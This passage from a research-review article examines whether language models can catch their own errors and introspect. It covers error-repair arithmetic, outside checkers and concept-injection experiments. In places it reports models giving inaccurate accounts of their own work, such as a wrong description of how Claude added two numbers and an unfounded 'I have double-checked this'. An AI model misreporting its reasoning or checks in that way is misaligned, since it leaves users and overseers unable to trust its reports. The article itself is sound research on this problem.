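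The models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. They reached a right answer after wrong reasoning on 0.2% to 1.9% of all GSM8K problems, depending on the model, or about 5% to 11% of the problems on which their reasoning went wrong. The comparison with planted mistakes is slightly unfair, because these figures leave out natural mistakes that the model caught while reasoning. But a planted "3 + 4 = 6" is also easier to catch than a mistake the model would make on its own.

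Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested 13 models in *Fragile Thoughts* and found that small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy after a planted arithmetic error, while large models lost much less. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that recovery takes extra tokens, and that even a change of writing style partway through the chain of thought can make recovery less likely.

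### Error accumulation with a chance of repair

LeCun's formula for the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct, (1 − e)^n, assumes that no error is ever repaired. Suppose instead that the model catches each error with probability c, that errors are independent, and that every catch is a full repair. An error then survives with probability e(1 − c), so

P(correct) = (1 − e(1 − c))^n

With e = 0.01 and c = 0.9, repair reduces the error rate from 1% to 0.1% per token. An answer of 100 tokens is then right about 90% of the time, compared with 37% without repair.

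LeCun was right that a constant rate of uncorrected errors ruins a long enough answer. Self-correction with any fixed c below 1 doesn't prevent this, but it can greatly increase the length at which it happens. To keep a 10,000-token answer right 90% of the time, the model would have to catch about 99.9% of its errors.

The experiments give very different values for c. Gemma recovered from 72% of planted errors, by either repairing or bypassing them. At that rate, a 100-token answer would be right about 76% of the time. If Gemma recovered from only one error in ten, as the results on natural mistakes might suggest, the answer would be right about 40% of the time, hardly better than with no checking.

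The assumptions are also too generous. The formula leaves out false alarms, which were the main problem in 2023. If checking also makes one correct token in a thousand wrong, the 90% falls to 82%. The formula also treats errors and catches as independent, but a model is most likely to go wrong and least likely to recover at the hard steps. Suppose errors occur only at ten hard steps, each with a 10% chance of error, and the model catches half of them. The expected number of errors before checking is still one, but the answer is right only about 60% of the time.

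### Internal checks and outside ones

Models now complete tasks far longer than 10,000 tokens, often with outside help finding their mistakes. A coding agent runs its program and reads the error messages. A system that writes formal proofs submits each draft to a proof checker, software that accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

These tools detect errors and often locate them, which models often can't do themselves, so the model only has to find a fix. It can do this even if most of its attempts fail. If a model gets a difficult step right 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 97%, and the checker will identify it. Huang and colleagues used the answer key as a simple checker, and review, which had been useless without it, produced a gain of eight points.

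Internal checking also helps. Without outside tools, Qwen3-14B recovered from 84% of planted errors with its reasoning mode on, compared with 12% with it off. It is hard to measure how much internal and outside checks each contribute to a long task, because an agent that avoids a mistake before running its tests leaves no trace of having done so. But longer tasks need checking that is closer to perfect, and no internal check in these experiments comes near 99.9% on a model's own mistakes. The longest successes probably depend heavily on outside checks, at least where such checks exist.

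Outside checks have gaps too. A program can pass all its tests and still fail on an untested case, and a proof checker can accept a valid proof of a theorem that isn't the one its users wanted. Essays, legal advice and most other writing have no equivalent of a proof checker, so a model working alone has to rely on its own ability to detect mistakes.

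## Can a model report on its own internal states?

If a model could accurately describe its own processing, its mistakes would be easier to catch. Someone reading its legal advice could ask whether it had recalled a rule or guessed. Models readily answer such questions, but their answers can be wrong. When Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, but researchers who traced its computation found a different method.

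### Why asking is not enough

Training text contains many descriptions people have written of their own thoughts, so a model can learn to write convincing self-descriptions without drawing on its internal state. Even a true self-description may not depend on that state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because developers trained it to, not because it has inspected its own architecture.

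Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, requires a model's description of its internal state to meet three conditions besides accuracy. The description must depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. This dependence must be internal, so a model that infers its state from what it has already written does not qualify. Finally, the model must register something about the state before putting it into words. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to write "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then write "love" only because of the stimulation. Its answer would be correct, but it would not have registered anything about its state beforehand.

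A model's reports about its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens, show how easily a test can go wrong. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Siyuan Song and colleagues looked more closely, as Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) describe in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. They found that the model generally reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the setting was, and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence. A different model could infer the temperature from the same text just as well.

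### Privileged access and second-order computation

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions that a test of introspection has to meet.

The first condition is privileged access, which means the report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain. Aoki and colleagues compare this to hunger. You can tell you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, while other people have to go by your face or what you say. The temperature reports don't meet this condition because the evidence was in the text, where anyone could read it.

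The second condition is second-order computation, which means the report must come from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". Using activations isn't enough, because everything a transformer does uses them. A model uses its activations to label a review as positive, and nobody calls that introspection. Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's size exceeds a threshold. The rule could be very accurate and would respond to something outside the text, but it wouldn't represent the activation as an activation.

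This standard is stricter than the one in research on confidence, where a second-order signal only has to be partly independent of the process that produced the answer. Other definitions are also possible. Some philosophers think people learn about their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand other people, and Singh and colleagues accept that this looser kind of self-knowledge would be easier for a model to have.

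A model can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, and the models did so better than other models trained on the same information. But a model asked whether its answer to some question would be an even number could work out the answer and check. It would use information that an outsider lacks, without representing anything about its own processing. The advantage also doesn't always appear. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour just as accurately as the other learned to predict its own.

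Singh and colleagues consider a study by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result. The study trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose condos, refrigerators and other things on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person was assigned random weights for five attributes, and the training examples included the choices but never the weights. When asked about the weights in a separate conversation, the models gave answers that had a correlation of about 0.5 with the weights that drove their choices. The models couldn't have worked out random weights from common sense, and the guesses of models without this training were nearly useless. However, the training may also have stored facts about these preferences, which the models later recalled like any other fact.

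### Labels computed from activations

In a test called self-report classification, researchers compute a label from a model's activations, show the model some texts with their labels, and ask it to label new texts. Li Ji-An and colleagues used short descriptions of behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. They trained a probe to separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour and used its readings as labels. Models predicted these labels well above chance.

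Singh and colleagues point out that a model can predict the probe's readings by judging the behaviour, without any access to its own activations. To check, they shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The probe's readings still depended on the activations, so a model with access to them could in principle have predicted the readings. But the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label. In another version of the test, the labels came from the direction along which activations varied most. Probes given only the input vectors, before the network had processed them, predicted these labels at least as well as the models did.

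*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can report how strongly their activations represent a possible answer. One prompt cites an encyclopedia as saying that the capital of France is New York. As a model reasons about this, its activations may represent both Paris and New York. To measure how strongly they represented each city, the researchers inserted the activations into a separate run of the model and recorded how often it mentioned that city. They sorted the results into low, medium and high. After 30 examples, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B predicted the right level 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

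Singh and colleagues then trained probes on only the starting vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and these probes scored 50% to 57%. The comparison slightly favors the probes, because they learned from 450 examples and the models from only 30. Still, the names alone contain a good deal of information about the label, perhaps because models' beliefs are firmer about things that people often write about.

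Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues report two further results that the names can't easily explain. When the two models' levels differed, each model predicted its own level better than the other's. The researchers also injected an activation that encoded the false answer, without changing the text. Gemma then rated that answer "high" in 47% of cases, up from 17%, while injecting an unrelated belief changed little. Singh and colleagues reply that the injection may simply alter something Gemma computes from the names. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues agree that only evidence from inside the model could confirm a separate second-order mechanism.

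Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models can control their activations on request. But a model can raise its "morality" reading by writing a kind sentence. Aoki and colleagues prevented this by making four open models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score computed from its activations, with no explanation of what the score measured. In their main example, the activations drifted towards positive sentiment whether the score rewarded positive sentiment, rewarded negative sentiment or was random. Some other settings showed small effects, but none held across models and datasets.

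### Concept injection

Lindsey avoided the problem of clues in the text by putting a known state into the model. He computed each concept's vector from the activation just before the model replied to a prompt such as "Tell me about bread", subtracting averages as in Anthropic's work on emotions.

He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He added the vector while the model processed the question and answered. Control trials used the same text without an injection. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported a thought and named the right concept. The report also had to come before any mention of the concept, since a model that kept writing about bread could infer the injection from its own words.

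The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (both from 2025), succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way up the network. The publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which is too low for chance to explain the successes. But a denial from such a model is only weak evidence that nothing was injected. If half of all trials contain an injection and the model denies 80% of them, there is still a 44% chance of an injection when it says "no".

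The model missed most weak injections, and very strong ones disrupted its answers. After a strong injection of "dust", for example, it described a faint speck of dust as though one were present. Sometimes it denied detecting anything and then mentioned the concept anyway.

To test whether adding a vector simply makes a model more inclined to say yes, Lindsey asked unrelated questions whose answer was no. Adding vectors didn't increase the number of yes answers. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model detected them in only 9 of 100 trials.

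In another experiment, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and wrote an irrelevant answer for it, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. But if he had injected the "bread" vector while the model was reading the sentence, it more often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting "bread" after the answer, didn't have this effect. The model evidently used its earlier activations to judge whether the word was intentional, but it may only have checked how well "bread" fitted them, without representing them as an intention.

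### What a report depends on

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests which part of a concept's representation a model uses when it reports the concept. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens readings just before the answer. When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, the model said it had thought of rugby.

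They then computed concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each into a J-space part, built from at most 16 J-lens directions, and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They repeated the swap with each part, scaled to the same size. Swapping the J-space part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder and 88% for pure J-lens directions. When they swapped the remainder while holding the J-space at its original values, the rate fell from 5% to zero, so even this small effect had passed through the J-space.

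The researchers also adapted the injected-thought test. When they started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, the model's most likely choice for the thought was "elephant", a word that had appeared in the J-lens readings for the question. They then injected the J-lens direction for another word, such as "lightning", during the user's turn. In most trials, the model named the injected word as the thought, and the word didn't appear earlier in its reply.

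Some of this is expected, because the J-lens picks out directions that make a model more likely to say particular words. The test also measures what the model names rather than whether it notices anything, so these successes aren't comparable with Lindsey's 20%. But the injected direction had little effect on the reply until the question called for it. The model's report therefore depends on an internal state that the text doesn't reveal, which satisfies the first condition. It doesn't satisfy the second, because a model could name the word in the same way that it names the sentiment of a review.

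### A misleading prompt instead of an injection

In Lindsey's main experiment, the model's state is unusual in exactly the trials where the experimenter altered its activations, so a model that detects only that something is odd would do as well as one that detects the alteration itself. Singh and colleagues separated these two abilities by adding trials that left the activations unaltered but used an odd prompt, which told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, such as sushi, and had to relate everything to it.

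They tested five open models, since outside researchers have no access to Claude's activations. Four of the models often reported an injection when there was only a misleading prompt, and the fifth, Qwen2.5-72B, almost never reported anything. The table shows results for three of the five models when the only possible answers were "injected thought" and "no injected thought".

| Share of trials in which the model reported an injection | Nothing done | Real injection | Misleading prompt |
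|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 36% | 33% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 11% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 4% |

With only two choices, a model has no good way to describe a prompt that tells it to obsess over sushi, so these mistakes are weak evidence by themselves. But the models still confused injections with misleading prompts when Singh and colleagues offered "prompt manipulation" as a third choice. With one wording, Llama-3.1-70B called real injections "injection" 40% of the time and "prompt manipulation" 38% of the time. It called misleading prompts "injection" only 17% of the time, so it did distinguish the two to some extent.

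The models did best when the injection was in one of the first few layers, where adding a vector probably has much the same effect as changing a word. They scored even lower when it was in later layers, where Claude did best. The control therefore shows that a model can succeed in the two-choice test through a general sensitivity to oddness, but not that Claude did so. Singh and colleagues also grant that a model could monitor its own states without being able to tell what had caused them, so failing their test doesn't prove that a model can't introspect.

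### Noticing an injection without identifying it

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent answers and Llama in up to 32%, with no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. But Qwen named the right concept at most 14% of the time, and Llama at most 13%.

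When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Its wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept was injected. If the model had partial access to the injected concept, these guesses should have been related to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

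Three further results support this. First, the researchers replaced the model's acknowledgement of the instructions, "Ok.", with the injected word, such as "Bread." This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6% to 24% at one layer, but never raised detection by more than 11 percentage points. Second, they stopped the injection before the model began to reply. Detection hardly changed, but for injections in the later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often. Third, wrong guesses typically appeared about 12 words into the reply, while right ones took between 15 and 43 words, depending on the layer. Correct naming may therefore come mostly from the injection pushing the model towards the word as it writes.

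The "Bread." test also bears on the dispute about oddness. "Bread." is plainly out of place as a reply to a set of instructions, but it never led the models to report an injection when there hadn't been one. An odd word in the text evidently isn't enough to cause such a report, although a long prompt about an obsession may be.

Lederman and Mahowald found signs of a bias towards answering yes. At many layers, a model with an injected thought was as likely to say that *another* model had received a thought as to say that it had. Even at a layer without this problem, a strong injection made Qwen say in 29% of answers that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims, so the bias explains only part of the result. Lederman and Mahowald still tentatively conclude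 that the models can introspect. They compare the models to people who notice something about their own minds and then make up an explanation, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977.

In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues found more information about an injected concept's content in a model's answers. They injected one of nine concepts in an earlier part of the conversation and measured how much the model's later answer revealed about which one it was. The answer carried up to 1.66 bits, about half of the 3.17 bits needed to identify one concept out of nine with certainty. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can leave traces that make a word more likely even if the model doesn't recognise where those traces came from.

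The results are weaker still for emotions in small models. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting pain, sadness and fear into models with 7 to 8 billion weights. In 106 of 108 combinations of model, emotion, wording and strength, the model never named the emotion in a trial where a report based on the text alone did not. Lindsey's best results came from the most capable models he tested, so these findings may not apply to larger models.

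### The search for a mechanism

Singh and colleagues say that behavioural tests can't settle the question, and that researchers need to find a separate second-order process inside the model. They cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* as a first step. In that paper, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B and traced the process that determines whether the model reports a thought.

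The researchers found a two-stage mechanism. Features they call gates are active when nothing is unusual and make the model more likely to answer "No". An injection activates some of a very large number of other features, called evidence carriers, each of which responds to particular kinds of disturbance. Together these suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes". When the researchers reset the most important gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from a run with an injection into a run without one, the model falsely reported a thought in up to 25% of trials. Resetting the gates had much less effect on the model's ability to name the concept once the researchers had written "Yes, I detect an injected thought" for it than it had on detection. That fits Lederman and Mahowald's view that noticing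 and naming are separate.

Macar and colleagues also found that, for pairs of concepts that the model often detected, the difference between the two vectors triggered a report in both directions 23% of the time. If the vectors were only pushing the model along a single "yes" direction, a vector and its exact opposite couldn't both trigger a report.

The ability comes from post-training. The base version of Gemma reported a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, instruction tuning didn't help, but the next stage, direct preference optimisation, did. This method trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Post-training also seems to suppress the ability, perhaps because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. Removing Gemma's "refusal" direction raised its detection rate from 11% to 64%, with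 false alarms in 7% of trials. Adding one trained vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts, without any false alarms.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, designed a task that a model can't pass just by tending to answer yes. The model sees ten labelled tokens, the researchers add a vector at one of them or at none, and the model has to give that token's label or answer "none". Three models with 4 to 12 billion weights found the right token 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. Llama also named a token in 37% of the trials where the researchers hadn't added a vector.

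Random vectors of the same size brought the score below 10%, so a large disturbance isn't enough. Replacing the token with the concept's name, without an injection, didn't produce accurate answers either. This is a partial reply to Singh and colleagues, because an odd word in the text didn't have the same effect as an injection. One group of attention heads affected whether a model reported a change, and another affected which position it gave. When the researchers restored the first group to its normal values, the model tended to answer "none" even though the second group still encoded the position.

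It is hard to say whether any of this is second-order. Gates that switch off when something unusual happens are more complicated than a rule with a threshold, but they could have the same effect. Singh and colleagues suggest looking for a feature that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing, that other parts of the model use to hedge or change course, and that doesn't just respond to a cue such as the size of an activation. Gemma's gates respond to many different injections. A next step would be to test whether they also respond to a misleading prompt, and whether they affect anything besides the answer to this one question.

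Zou and colleagues count anomaly detection as a form of introspection, not an alternative to it, if the report depends on an internal change and isn't a direct translation of that change into words. The two sides largely agree that some models can respond to a change in their activations that the text doesn't show, but they disagree about whether a model that detects only that something is odd has represented its own state.

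*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes instead to judge introspection by whether a model's decision and its report about that decision share computational structure. This criterion suits ordinary questions better than tests with injected thoughts do. Claude's account of how it adds would fail this criterion if it came only from what people write about addition.

### What error detection needs

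A model can catch its own mistakes without introspecting in the strict sense. The kind of second-order signal studied in research on confidence is enough if the model acts on it. Having this signal is what *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls monitoring, and acting on it is what the paper calls control. Neither requires the model to represent the answer as its own or to represent itself as checking it. A spelling checker finds mistakes without representing itself as a checker, and the attention heads that compare two numbers in a solution may work similarly.

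A check on whether an answer fits a question can also work on answers from any source, as when Gemma checked another model's answers. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku may be able to answer a question about its own knowledge without inspecting that knowledge, because its mechanism for recognising familiar names seems, according to Lindsey, to be separate from the ones that retrieve facts.

Even accurate introspection wouldn't guarantee a correct answer. A model might accurately report that it had recalled a date rather than worked it out, and the date could still be wrong. A model may also write "I have double-checked this" only because people write that after checking. Or it may check an answer and be unable to report that it did. Counting the errors a model catches is therefore a more useful way to find out how well it checks its work than asking it.
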